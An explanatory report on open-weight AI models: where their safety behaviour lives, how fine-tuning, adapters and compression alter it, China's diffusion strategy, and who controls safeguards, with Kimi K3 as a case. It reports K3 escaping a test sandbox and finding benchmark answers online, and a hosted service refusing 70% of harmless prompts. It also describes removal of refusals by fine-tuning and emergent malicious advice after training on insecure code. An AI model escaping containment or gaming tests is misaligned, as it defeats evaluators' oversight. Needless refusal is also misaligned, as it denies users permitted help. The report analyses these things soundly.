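# Safety consequences of winning AI adoption through cheap, adaptable open models

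## Open-weight models and where their safety behaviour comes from

An open-weight model is an AI model whose learned parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls or authorises, and people use it through an app or a programming interface. DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 are open-weight, while the models behind ChatGPT and Claude are closed. In recent years a number of companies, many of them Chinese, have pursued a diffusion-first strategy, giving away capable language models and seeking influence or revenue through their widespread use. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers.

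A developer that releases a model's weights loses some of its ways of keeping the model safe. How the model came to behave as it does determines which safeguards are included in the download and which are lost.

### Weights and degrees of access

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. The finished model is little more than these numbers and a program that calculates with them, so it can be copied like any other computer file. gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in August 2025, has 116.8 billion parameters and takes up 60.8 GiB of storage, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The smaller gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion parameters and runs on machines with as little as 16 GB of memory.

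The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, ranks models by how much access outsiders have to them. At the most restricted level, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the next three levels, people can use it only through one application, other software can call it through a programming interface, and customers can also fine-tune it on the developer's servers without holding the weights. All of these models count as closed. Customers can therefore modify some closed models, but the developer can see what they are doing and can refuse. The developer loses that oversight at the next level, where users can download the weights.

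Many people call downloadable models "open source", usually wrongly. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also written one for AI. It requires a developer to let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build something substantially equivalent. The developer may withhold data it cannot share, but must describe them. Meta's Llama models do not meet this definition because they have restrictive licences and come without training code. Qwen3 and R1 have permissive licences, but a permissive licence only covers what people may do with the weights, not how the developer made them. This matters for safety because someone who downloads an open-weight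 model usually cannot check what the developer removed from the training data, or whether it removed anything.

### What is in the file and what is not

OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss lets readers follow one model through the stages that shape its behaviour. Stronger open-weight models have appeared since, but gpt-oss remains unusually well documented. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release.

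Safety work starts with the choice of pretraining data. Developers gather text from the internet and remove duplicates, junk, and sometimes dangerous material. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused a filter from its earlier model GPT-4o to take out harmful content, chiefly hazardous biosecurity knowledge. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets by about half. Users who download the model cannot switch this filtering off, because it happened before the model was trained, but they can try to restore the missing knowledge.

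The next step is pretraining, in which the model works through trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words), learns to predict what follows, and acquires most of its core knowledge. This is the expensive part. The larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours of computation on Nvidia's H100 chips, and building a leading model from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The model file contains everything that pretraining produces, both useful and dangerous.

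Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse a wide range of requests, such as those for illicit advice, and to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round refusals. This safety behaviour is also stored in the model file. Safety training adjusts the same weights that store grammar and chemistry, and anyone who can change the weights can change its results, often cheaply.

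The last group of protections, system-level safeguards, is outside the weights. A company that serves a model can filter its inputs and outputs, check who holds an account, monitor use, and cut customers off. A developer can publish a filter alongside its weights, and Casper and colleagues think this is worth doing, but they add that users who hold the model can trivially disable it. OpenAI explained that it chose the title "model card" over "system card" because other people would build the systems, and some of them would have to add their own safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's products.

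OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank instructions by source, so that a system message outranks a message from the application's developer, which outranks the user's. The tendency to obey the system message is in the weights, but whoever runs the model writes the message itself. A rule such as "do not discuss medication doses" can therefore disappear when someone else runs the same weights, even though nobody has tampered with the model.

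A model's name is therefore not enough to predict how it will behave. A host, the company that runs a model on its servers and gives others access, may add strict filters to an open-weight model. A deployer, the organisation that builds the model into a product, may add more filters or none. Tests of a developer's own app measure the weights and the surrounding safeguards together, so the results do not apply to the downloaded weights alone.

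### How one model becomes another

People usually modify the models they download. A modifier is anyone who changes a model's weights, and the result is a derivative. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face into family trees. The tree that begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives across five generations. Eighteen of them were made directly from Granite 3.1, of which five were fine-tuned versions and thirteen were compressed copies.

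Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as legal drafts or conversations in a language the original handles badly. Full fine-tuning can change every weight and produces a new file as large as the original. It needs far more memory than running the model, because the computer must store a correction for each weight as well as the weight itself. Full fine-tuning of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, took 1.2 terabytes of memory.

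Low-rank adapters get round most of this cost. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from a guess that the change needed to adapt a model is much simpler than the model. The weights of a network sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Their method freezes each chosen matrix W and learns only a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one, and multiplying them gives a matrix of the same shape as W. A square matrix in GPT-3 with 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns has 150,994,944 entries, and full fine-tuning would adjust all of them. With a rank of 4, B and A have 12,288 × 4 entries each, or 98,304 in total, which is one for every 1,536 in the original. Hu and colleagues corrected only some of GPT-3's matrices in this way. The file saved for each new task shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB, and the memory needed for training fell from 1.2 terabytes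 to 350 GB.

A modifier can share the small file alone, and others can attach it to their own copy of the base model. The modifier can instead do the addition once and save W′, which makes the derivative look like any other full set of weights.

So small a correction is enough for most purposes. In experiments reported in *LoRA Without Regret*, by the American AI company Thinking Machines, adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning on the small and medium-sized datasets typical of post-training, but fell behind when the data exceeded what the adapter could hold. In reinforcement learning, where the model improves by trial and reward, even a rank 1 adapter was enough. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, that means training about 3 million numbers. However, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods leave weight matrices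 with very different internal structure, so two derivatives that score alike on the intended task may still differ on other tasks.

Merging requires no training. The modifier takes two or more models of the same design, usually related ones, and combines their corresponding weights, in the simplest case by averaging them. The resulting model may mix several developers' safety training in unknown proportions.

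Compression makes a model cheaper to run. Pruning deletes weights that seem to contribute little, while quantization keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. gpt-oss-120b would take up about 234 GB at the common 16 bits per parameter, but OpenAI stored most of its weights at 4.25 bits per parameter, so it fits on a single 80 GB chip. Because OpenAI did this during post-training, its safety tests apply to the compressed model. When somebody else quantizes a model after release, the weights differ slightly from the ones the original developer tested.

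In distillation, a "student" model trains on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have obtained highly capable students from as few as 1,000 examples. This doesn't require the teacher's weights, so the teacher can be a closed model. Strictly speaking, the new model is a derivative of the original student model. It learns from the teacher only what the chosen answers show, so answers that include no refusals don't teach it to refuse.

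Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which pruning, merging, quantization and distillation each impaired a model's safety. They also note that research on resistance to tampering has dealt mainly with fine-tuning, so these other methods are less well understood.

### Three things that people call safety

"Safe" has at least three meanings in this literature. It can mean that a model refuses harmful requests, that it lacks the knowledge that would make its help dangerous, or that it pursues the goals its developer and deployer intend, whether or not anyone is watching. Evidence about one is not evidence about the others, and treating it as such causes much confusion.

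Refusal tests don't measure what a model could do if its refusals were removed. Alibaba's technical report on its Qwen-2.5 models includes a brief safety evaluation which, according to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), showed that the models seldom complied with requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. But a model that refuses to explain a fraud may still contain the information needed to explain it, and will keep that information after someone trains the refusal away. OpenAI assessed refusal and capability separately for gpt-oss. It tested what the released model would refuse, then fine-tuned internal copies for biological and cyber tasks to see what the model could do for a determined attacker. Even these copies fell short of the level that OpenAI calls "High" capability.

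*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the converse case. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text about dual-use biology, and skipped the usual training that turns a model into a chatbot. The resulting models knew little about the filtered topics but had never learned to decline questions about them. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the models used it and did well. *Deep Ignorance* points out that a person who can find such a passage could also read it without the model's help, which limits the damage.

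Filtering a model's training data does not guarantee that the model lacks the filtered knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that the filter applied to gpt-oss was ineffective while other attempts worked well, apparently because of details of implementation. They conclude that filtering out a whole scientific field can leave a lasting gap in a model's knowledge, but that filtering does not durably instil simpler tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. The gap is also hard to measure. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on a widely used four-choice test of hazardous biology, compared with 25% for guessing.

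Whether a model pursues its intended goals is a separate matter from what it knows and what it refuses. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes models that gave malicious advice on unrelated topics after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code. Because the training examples were about code, there is no reason to expect that a test of biological knowledge would have shown a change. A refusal test might also have missed it, since such tests use harmful requests and these models could give harmful replies to innocent ones.

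Whether a model pursues intended goals also depends on whose intentions count. Someone who downloads gpt-oss may write the system, developer and user messages themselves. If that person means harm, a model that follows them faithfully is still pursuing intended goals, and its good behaviour in this sense makes it more useful for causing harm.

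## The strategy of winning users with cheap open models

A company with a diffusion-first strategy puts wide use of its models ahead of having the most capable one. The more familiar strategy is to build the best model and charge for access, which takes far more money. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports 2025 AI spending of at least $350 billion for Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google, and less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers, though another estimate puts the Chinese figure as high as $98 billion. A company with the smaller budget will struggle to stay ahead on capability, but it may not need to. Many customers want a model that sorts emails or writes routine code, and the second-best model is good enough for them if it is cheap.

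A company can also win users with a closed model, by giving away a chatbot or selling access at a loss. Publishing the weights can spread the model further, because other people can then run it in places where its developer doesn't operate and build products its developer never considered.

Cheap open models can also be strong. Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) it ranked third on one index of model performance, behind two Claude models. Hugging Face's autumn report put the leading open models two to five months behind closed models with similar scores, at about a tenth of the cost in some uses, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). In a test of web-page design, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. GLM-5.2's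 list price was $4.40 per million tokens of output, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5.

List prices exaggerate the saving. Rockbridge Network Korea, a South Korean think tank, found that Chinese models' output prices were about 1/34 of those of comparable top models, but that a full benchmark run cost about a quarter as much (Lee, 2026, *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*). The gap probably shrank because the cheaper models generated more tokens to finish the same work. Prices can also go up. DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). However, customers who dislike a developer's new price can move an open-weight model to another host, which they cannot do with a closed one.

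### Why companies give their weights away

*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, by Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) of the Indian think tank Takshashila, uses an estimate of around $200 million for the cost of training a frontier open-weight model. It also cites the $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for R1, but that covers only the reasoning training DeepSeek added to its existing base model. Some developers may save money by distilling their rivals' models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese companies of doing this, and a White House official accused Moonshot of it after Kimi K3 came out. Even so, a company that gives its model away needs some other return.

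Developers of open models usually make money through paid hosting. Most customers do not want to buy and maintain the servers that a large model needs, so they pay someone to run it for them. Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but switched to open releases after DeepSeek released R1. Li Zixuan, a director at Zhipu, explained that the company could become famous for its open models and still earn money from its API. "You need to expand the cake first", Li said in an interview quoted in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026).

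Any host can serve an open model's weights, and a host that paid nothing for training can charge less than the company that trained it. Alibaba is better placed than most because it owns a large cloud business, where developers who start with a free Qwen model may later rent computing power. Its cloud revenue grew 34% in the year to the September 2025 quarter. Kotasthane and colleagues attribute much of that growth to developers building on Qwen, although the revenue figure doesn't separate out their contribution. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that companies which only develop models struggle to make money from open source. Meinhardt and colleagues considered the long-term viability of all these business models uncertain.

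Chinese companies also release open models because many foreigners will not use a service run from China. Li said that Zhipu had to be open to enter the American market at all, since "people just don't accept your API". An American company that runs GLM on its own machines sends no prompts to Zhipu. In the Rockbridge survey of 102 small and medium-sized South Korean companies, 80.2% named data leaks as a concern about Chinese models. Local hosting largely addresses that concern.

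Advocates of openness often add that outside developers improve the model for free. Cheung and Wang think this helps Chinese developers make up for a shortage of hardware. But Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said in August 2025 that publishing weights does not improve the base model, though it does help a company find customers, such as a start-up that trains a legal assistant on top of Kimi K2. The case is stronger that model developers benefit from each other's work. The analyst Kevin Xu, whom Kotasthane and colleagues cite, argues that Chinese labs save money by building on each other's published models, while each closed American lab pays to solve the same problems alone.

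Open models also benefit chipmakers. A company such as Huawei can use the weights to tune its hardware and software to a popular model without waiting for the developer's help. This matters because Chinese chips lag behind Nvidia's. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

Free models also hurt competitors. If a downloadable model is good enough for most commercial work, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cannot charge as much for theirs, and they have less to spend on the next generation. This tactic makes most sense for a company that is behind. In March 2024, when Moonshot's models were still closed, Yang said that a company with a leading model would very likely be irrational to give it away, but that laggards might. Moonshot began publishing weights the following year. By the same reasoning, a Chinese developer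 that pulled clearly ahead would have a motive to stop publishing its weights.

Some Chinese companies already hold back their best models. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has published most of the Qwen family but sells Qwen 3 Max only through its API. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press accounts of an argument inside Alibaba in January 2026, in which the technical team wanted to release everything and managers cared more about revenue from paid access.

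### What the Chinese state gains

Liang also told investors that China has only 5% as much computing power as the United States, and that this puts it two years behind. Commentators have concluded from the shortage that labs with few training chips do better by pooling their results, and also that Chinese companies publish weights because they lack the chips to serve users themselves and must leave that to foreign hosts. Kotasthane and colleagues reject the second explanation. They write that Chinese cloud providers have had spare capacity for running models, and that Alibaba, which has more chips than any domestic rival, has also released the most models, while smaller start-ups often tried to charge for access first. Their evidence does not address the argument about training.

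The government has its own uses for published weights. Ministries, banks and the armed forces can run a downloaded model offline on classified data, and no supplier can cut them off. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI+" plan, which sets targets for using AI in science, industry, public services, government and international cooperation. Luong describes the plan as making widespread adoption the central principle of Chinese AI policy. Cheap models that factories and hospitals can adapt to their own work suit this plan.

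Luong also argues that Chinese factories and logistics companies generate data about the physical world as they use open models, that developers can use this data to train better models, and that American export controls on chips do little to prevent this. The argument depends on the data getting back to the developers. A factory that runs downloaded weights on its own computers can keep its data to itself, and many will want to.

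China's main vehicle abroad is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it launched in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 founding members, including Indonesia, Brazil, South Africa, Pakistan and Russia. President Xi Jinping promised to help developing countries close the gap in AI, and China plans to offer about 5,000 training places. Chatham House sees popular models and the new organisation as supporting each other, since few governments would listen to China on AI rules if nobody wanted its technology. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, hopes the models will spread China's rules more directly. Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules" and expects countries that adopt the models to accept the accompanying technical standards and governance norms as a matter of course.

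So far, it is only a hope that the spread of Chinese models will bring support for China's position on AI governance. Developers don't have to accept that position to download Qwen, and those from Seoul to Nairobi have practical reasons for choosing it. South Korea, where available figures show Chinese models have spread fastest, is not a founding member of WAICO.

### Whether the state planned it

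Under the heading "State-Directed Open AI", Luong gives evidence of generous Chinese state support. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by up to half, and the authorities subsidise users' access to models. Kotasthane and colleagues add that provinces pay 20% to 50% of the cloud computing costs of training a model. They quote Luong's conclusion that China's approach is "a coherent doctrine" and not a second-best response to export controls. But in the introduction to the same paper, Luong calls it an open question whether China chose this approach or was forced into it.

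The order of events suggests that companies, rather than the party-state, led the move to open models. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Kotasthane and colleagues know of no evidence that the party-state was involved. Over the next six months, Baidu and Moonshot moved from mainly closed models towards open ones, according to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”*. The AI+ plan came in August, after most of these decisions, and WAICO followed nearly a year later. Luong traces official enthusiasm for a domestic AI industry open to outside developers back to the national AI plan of 2017, but several of the best-known Chinese companies kept their flagship models closed for years under that plan.

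The subsidies probably encouraged open models indirectly, by keeping many competitors in business. By early 2026 developers had registered 820 language models with the Chinese regulator, and the competition made it hard to charge for anything. The subsidies did not favor open models directly, since cheap electricity and computing help closed models just as much, and ByteDance kept Doubao closed under the same government as Alibaba. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that state support was substantial but "not the sole determinant" of success. Lim and Wen (2026), in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*, similarly write that the prevalence of open models in China suits Xi's diplomatic message, though "not necessarily by geopolitical design".

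The most likely explanation is that companies published weights for commercial reasons and the government then found the results useful. The government could still stop these releases. The Ministry of Commerce has met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models, and Kotasthane and colleagues expect restrictions to begin around late 2028. Such limits would affect only future models, since nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

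### The American answer

The White House adopted part of this reasoning in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan argues that open models could become global standards in business and research, so the United States needs leading open models founded on American values. It lets developers decide whether to release their models openly, and proposes to help start-ups and academics get computing power. It also calls for exporting complete packages of American chips, models and applications to allied countries, which is another way to win users but does not require open weights.

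OpenAI published gpt-oss about two weeks later. American developers have since released several much larger models, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion parameters, and Thinking Machines' Inkling, with 952 billion, but these are exceptions. In five of the first seven months of 2026, the largest original open model from an American developer had fewer than 130 billion parameters, while the largest Chinese model of each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an account of Hugging Face's summer report.

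Most American open models above 100 billion parameters were Chinese models that US developers had fine-tuned, compressed, converted to another format or adapted to particular hardware. Among companies, Nvidia and AMD published the most new models, with more than 200 each. Both sell chips, and a free model that runs well on their chips helps sell them, whoever trained it. An American release can therefore help spread a Chinese model.

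Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has asked for lower American barriers to open-source AI so that it can compete with Chinese models. Mozilla reported in September 2026 that a major American lab had resumed publishing model weights in the previous six weeks, and that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

### Downloads

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) puts the Chinese share of Hugging Face downloads at 17.1% and the American share at 15.8%. It counts each user once a day per model, leaves out models with fewer than 200 downloads, and includes a download only if the model is less than a year old. Hugging Face (2026) gives a much higher Chinese share, 41%, in its spring report for the preceding year.

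The later date explains some of the difference, and the treatment of copies may explain more. If a hobbyist compresses a Qwen model and uploads the result, an analyst can credit the downloads to the hobbyist or to Alibaba. In the ranking that gives China 17.1%, unaffiliated users and international online groups together have 57.6%. The most downloaded account, with 16.4%, belongs to a community that packages other developers' models for use on personal computers, and some of those files are Chinese models under another name. The sources agree that Chinese models are ahead, even though their exact share is uncertain. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) combined downloads with derivatives and other measures, and found that Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and have since widened their lead.

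Download totals are much less reliable than shares, and the published figures cannot all be measuring the same thing. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August 2026 that its models had received more than 3 billion downloads in six months. In the same month, Chatham House repeated a press figure of nearly 1 billion for Qwen's entire history. China's industry ministry claims more than 10 billion for all Chinese open models, according to *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion downloads, after removing repeats, for 851,000 models from every country over five years.

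Much of the inflation in download counts comes from programs that test or restart themselves automatically, which may fetch the same model thousands of times without anyone using it. One small model that helps search engines compare sentences was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months, according to a summary of the summer report by news.baeke.info (2026), but only 5,156 people had marked it as a favourite. Among models of known size, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. Raw counts are therefore weak evidence about the large models that raise most of the safety concerns.

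Downloads can also understate use, since a host needs to download Kimi K3 only once to serve it to a million people. One alternative is to measure traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that processed the most text there in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. But Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter because its customers are not typical and its figures favour models that are hard to reach any other way. Developers may also try a model without coming to rely on it. In Mozilla's survey of developers, more used open models than closed ones (79% against 71%), but open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production.

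### Derivatives

Published counts of Qwen derivatives run from 100,000 to 300,000. The figure of 151,448 comes from Hugging Face's summer report, which Constellation Research quotes.

| Published | Qwen derivatives | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | over 100,000 | Hugging Face, rounded (Luong) |
| March 2026 | over 113,000 | Models built on Qwen on Hugging Face |
| March 2026 | over 200,000 | All models on Hugging Face tagged "Qwen" |
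| August 2026 | 151,448 | Models built on Qwen on Hugging Face |
| August 2026 | over 300,000 | Alibaba's own figure for its whole ecosystem |
| November 2026 | over 170,000 | Models built on Qwen, from Hugging Face's autumn report |

Much of the difference between these counts comes from growth. Developers added between 180 and 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, which accounts for most of the rise from 113,000 to 151,448. At that rate, the total would reach about 175,000 after another four months, which fits the November figure.

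The two highest counts use broader definitions. Hugging Face's 200,000 includes models that are tagged "Qwen" but do not appear in its narrower count, and anyone can add that tag. Alibaba's 300,000 is not limited to Hugging Face. CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, reports it alongside the 151,448 that developers had created "on Hugging Face alone". Many of the rest are probably on ModelScope, Alibaba's own model-sharing platform. The narrower Hugging Face count is better for comparing developers, and it gives Qwen 2.6 times as many derivatives as all of Meta's models together. Even this figure is approximate, because some uploaders do not record which model they started from.

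Many derivatives are compressed copies rather than new products, and most attract little interest. According to 华尔街见闻, 85.6% of all models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of models account for 99.2% of downloads. The number of Qwen derivatives measures how many times people have changed or repackaged the model, but not how many people depend on the results.

### South Korea

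The most detailed national figures come from the Rockbridge study by the business professor Choi Seong-jin. Choi examined 1,845 derivatives that accounts linked to South Korea had published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Of these, 49.3% started from Chinese models, 35.9% from American ones and 14.9% from South Korean ones (Moon, 2026, *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models*). In 2023, the Chinese share was 1.2% and the American share was 79.5%. The Chinese share rose to 22% in 2025. Almost all of the 2026 derivatives of Chinese models, 864 in total, were based on Qwen.

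None of the 102 companies in the study's survey said they were using Chinese AI services, according to 李 and 唐 (2026), in *韩智库报告：今年1至8月，韩国近半新AI模型基于中国基模*. But when Choi looked at the public code of 57 individual developers, 14 had projects that involved Chinese models. These results are compatible, since individuals experiment with whatever is cheap and easy to change, while companies must think about contracts and compliance. A company may also run Qwen on its own servers, or buy a product built on it, without regarding that as using a Chinese service. An official at one South Korean start-up told Moon that the company mainly used Qwen and DeepSeek for services with heavy traffic.

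Companies that set out to avoid foreign models can still end up using them. The South Korean government has put about 200 billion won ($151 million) into a programme to develop domestic alternatives. Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company, was a contender until the programme eliminated it in 2026 because its model contained components from Qwen.

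## Who can set, change or withdraw a model's safety features

All this copying would matter little for safety if the original developers still controlled how the copies behave. The case against the diffusion-first strategy is that they do not. It has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The strategy spreads copies of a model's weights.
2. Whoever holds a copy can change the safety features inside it and omit those outside it.
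3. Some holders remove safeguards on purpose, and others lose them by accident.
4. Deployers often do not restore what is missing.
5. Nobody else reliably checks.

Conclusion: the last modifier or deployer, not the original developer, determines how safe the product is.

Download and derivative counts leave little doubt that the weights have spread. The argument needs both premise 2, which is about what holders can do, and premises 3 to 5, which are about what people actually do. The conclusion would be true but fairly harmless if holders could remove the safeguards but were careful to keep them. If holders couldn't remove them, the original developer could step in whenever a deployer was careless.

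Releasing an open model lets whoever downloads it make the final decision about its safety features, but many holders will never use that power. A company that downloads Qwen and changes nothing, for example, keeps Alibaba's safety training.

### Three arrangements

Bengio and colleagues sort technical safeguards by stage: training the model, building it into a product, and monitoring its use afterwards. A closed model's developer can apply safeguards at every stage, but an open-weight model's developer can be sure of applying them only during training, and people who modify the model can undo some of those. Who controls the later stages depends on whether people use the model through a host or run a modified version themselves.

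| Power over safeguards | Closed model | Open model run by a host | Self-run derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set | The developer; a deployer can add its own | The developer sets those in the weights; the host and deployer set the rest | The modifier can reset those in the weights; whoever runs the model sets the rest |
| Remove | The developer; customers only as far as it allows | The host; a deployer can remove only its own | The modifier and whoever runs the model |
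| Monitor | The developer, across all customers | The host, across its own customers | Only whoever runs the model |
| Update | The developer, for everyone at once | The host, if it chooses to install a new version | The modifier, who may have to repeat the modification on the new version |
| Withdraw | The developer can close an account or retire the model | The host can cut off a customer, who can go to another host | Only whoever runs the model, and only that copy |

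A closed developer can also remove safeguards for selected users. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government testing institutes, compares Moonshot's Kimi K3 with American closed models. The institutes tested the American models with system-level safeguards switched off, presumably by arrangement with the developers, while the public versions kept theirs on. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who runs the model can choose to remove its safeguards, and the developer has no say in who does.

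### Kimi K3 before and after 27 July 2026

Moonshot launched K3 in its own apps and API on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. For those eleven days, K3 was in effect a closed model. Moonshot could add a filter, retrain the model or call off the release, and any change would reach every user. On 23 July, when Moonshot still had four days to make such changes, UK AISI and CAISI reported that K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking, but that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

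On 27 July Moonshot put the weights, a 1.56-terabyte download, on Hugging Face. The blogger Willison noted the same day in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) that OpenRouter was already offering the model from seven providers, most of them at Moonshot's own price. A day later the cloud company Hyperstack had K3 running on four of its own machines. Each machine needed a complete copy of the weights, and downloading all four in parallel took about 32 minutes, according to Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026).

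Moonshot keeps extensive powers over its own service. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026), in force since 4 August, allows the company to block or delete a user's content, freeze the account or stop providing the service, all without notice. By default, Moonshot puts a visible label and a hidden marker on AI-generated content, and it forbids users to remove them or attempt jailbreaks. It may also restrict what minors can do, and change or end the whole service. For business customers who use the API, a filter detects material such as explicit or violent content and returns an error, according to Moonshot AI's *Data processing & security*.

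None of these powers extends to a downloaded copy. Moonshot AI has no account to freeze and can't see prompts, and whoever runs the copy decides whether to label or filter anything. The download includes the model's safety training, but Moonshot's licence for K3 lets anyone fine-tune or modify the model and then share or sell it. The licence requires users to obey applicable law, and some laws place duties on those who modify models. But it doesn't list forbidden uses, require users to keep safeguards or include a clause for revoking it. Its more specific conditions protect Moonshot's income and name. For example, a product with more than 100 million monthly users must display "Kimi K3" prominently.

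### Why a release is irreversible

Moonshot could delete K3 from Hugging Face, but that would only stop new downloads from that page. Existing copies would still work, and their holders could share them elsewhere. Cheung and Wang point out that once people have modified the files and passed them along, neither the developer nor the regulator can see where they went. A developer that discovers a serious fault cannot warn everyone affected, because it doesn't know who they are.

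In August K3 escaped from a test sandbox, an environment meant to keep it isolated, and found a benchmark's answers online, which gave Moonshot one reason to revise it. In October Moonshot released a successor, K3.1 Pro, again on its own service first, with the weights due by 4 November. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, this lowered the new model's score from 90.5% to 81%, still well above K3's 33.3%. The change did not affect copies of K3 already in circulation. Moonshot can move its own users to the new version, but others who host or hold copies of K3 can decide whether to switch.

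Irreversibility also benefits the people who hold copies. A hospital that has tested one version of a model can keep it indefinitely, whereas the supplier of a closed model may change or retire it. The original developer also cannot weaken safeguards that a deployer has added. Under premise 2, holders can make a model safer as well as less safe, so the argument also needs evidence about what they do.

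### Hosts as a point of control

Many people use a large open model by sending prompts to a host rather than running their own copy. The host can apply most of the system-level safeguards that the developer of a closed model can. For these users, switching hosts can affect safety more than the publication of the weights does.

Moonshot retains some influence over the larger hosts. A company that sells access to language models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its group revenue exceeds $20 million over any twelve months. The newsletter Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Moonshot could therefore make safety filters a condition of these agreements, although the public licence does not require it to. Hosts can also impose conditions on their own customers. Databricks,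 an American data company that offers Kimi models, forbids customers from removing proprietary notices or using the models to build competing AI systems. A similar clause could forbid them from removing safeguards.

Getting hosts to run a model properly has been difficult even without asking them for safeguards. After Moonshot released an earlier model, K2 Thinking, users reported odd benchmark scores. Many of these came from wrong settings for how randomly the model picks its next word, but Moonshot then found widespread differences between its own service and those of other hosts. Moonshot wrote in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that the more open the weights and the more diverse the deployment channels, "the less controllable the quality becomes". It devised six checks and promised a public leaderboard of hosts' results. The checks cover settings, reading text in images, other visual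 questions, mathematics, the use of software tools and coding. None of them measures refusals or filtering, so a host could pass them all without any content filter.

Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, compared Moonshot's service with Together, a host that ran the official weights without a filter. Moonshot's service turned away 70% of harmless prompts and 98% of unsafe ones, while Together's turned away 4% and 86.5%. Most of the harmless prompts that Moonshot's service turned away got an empty reply, which Agarwal attributes to Moonshot's filter. Someone who tested only Moonshot's service could easily have concluded that the model itself was far too cautious.

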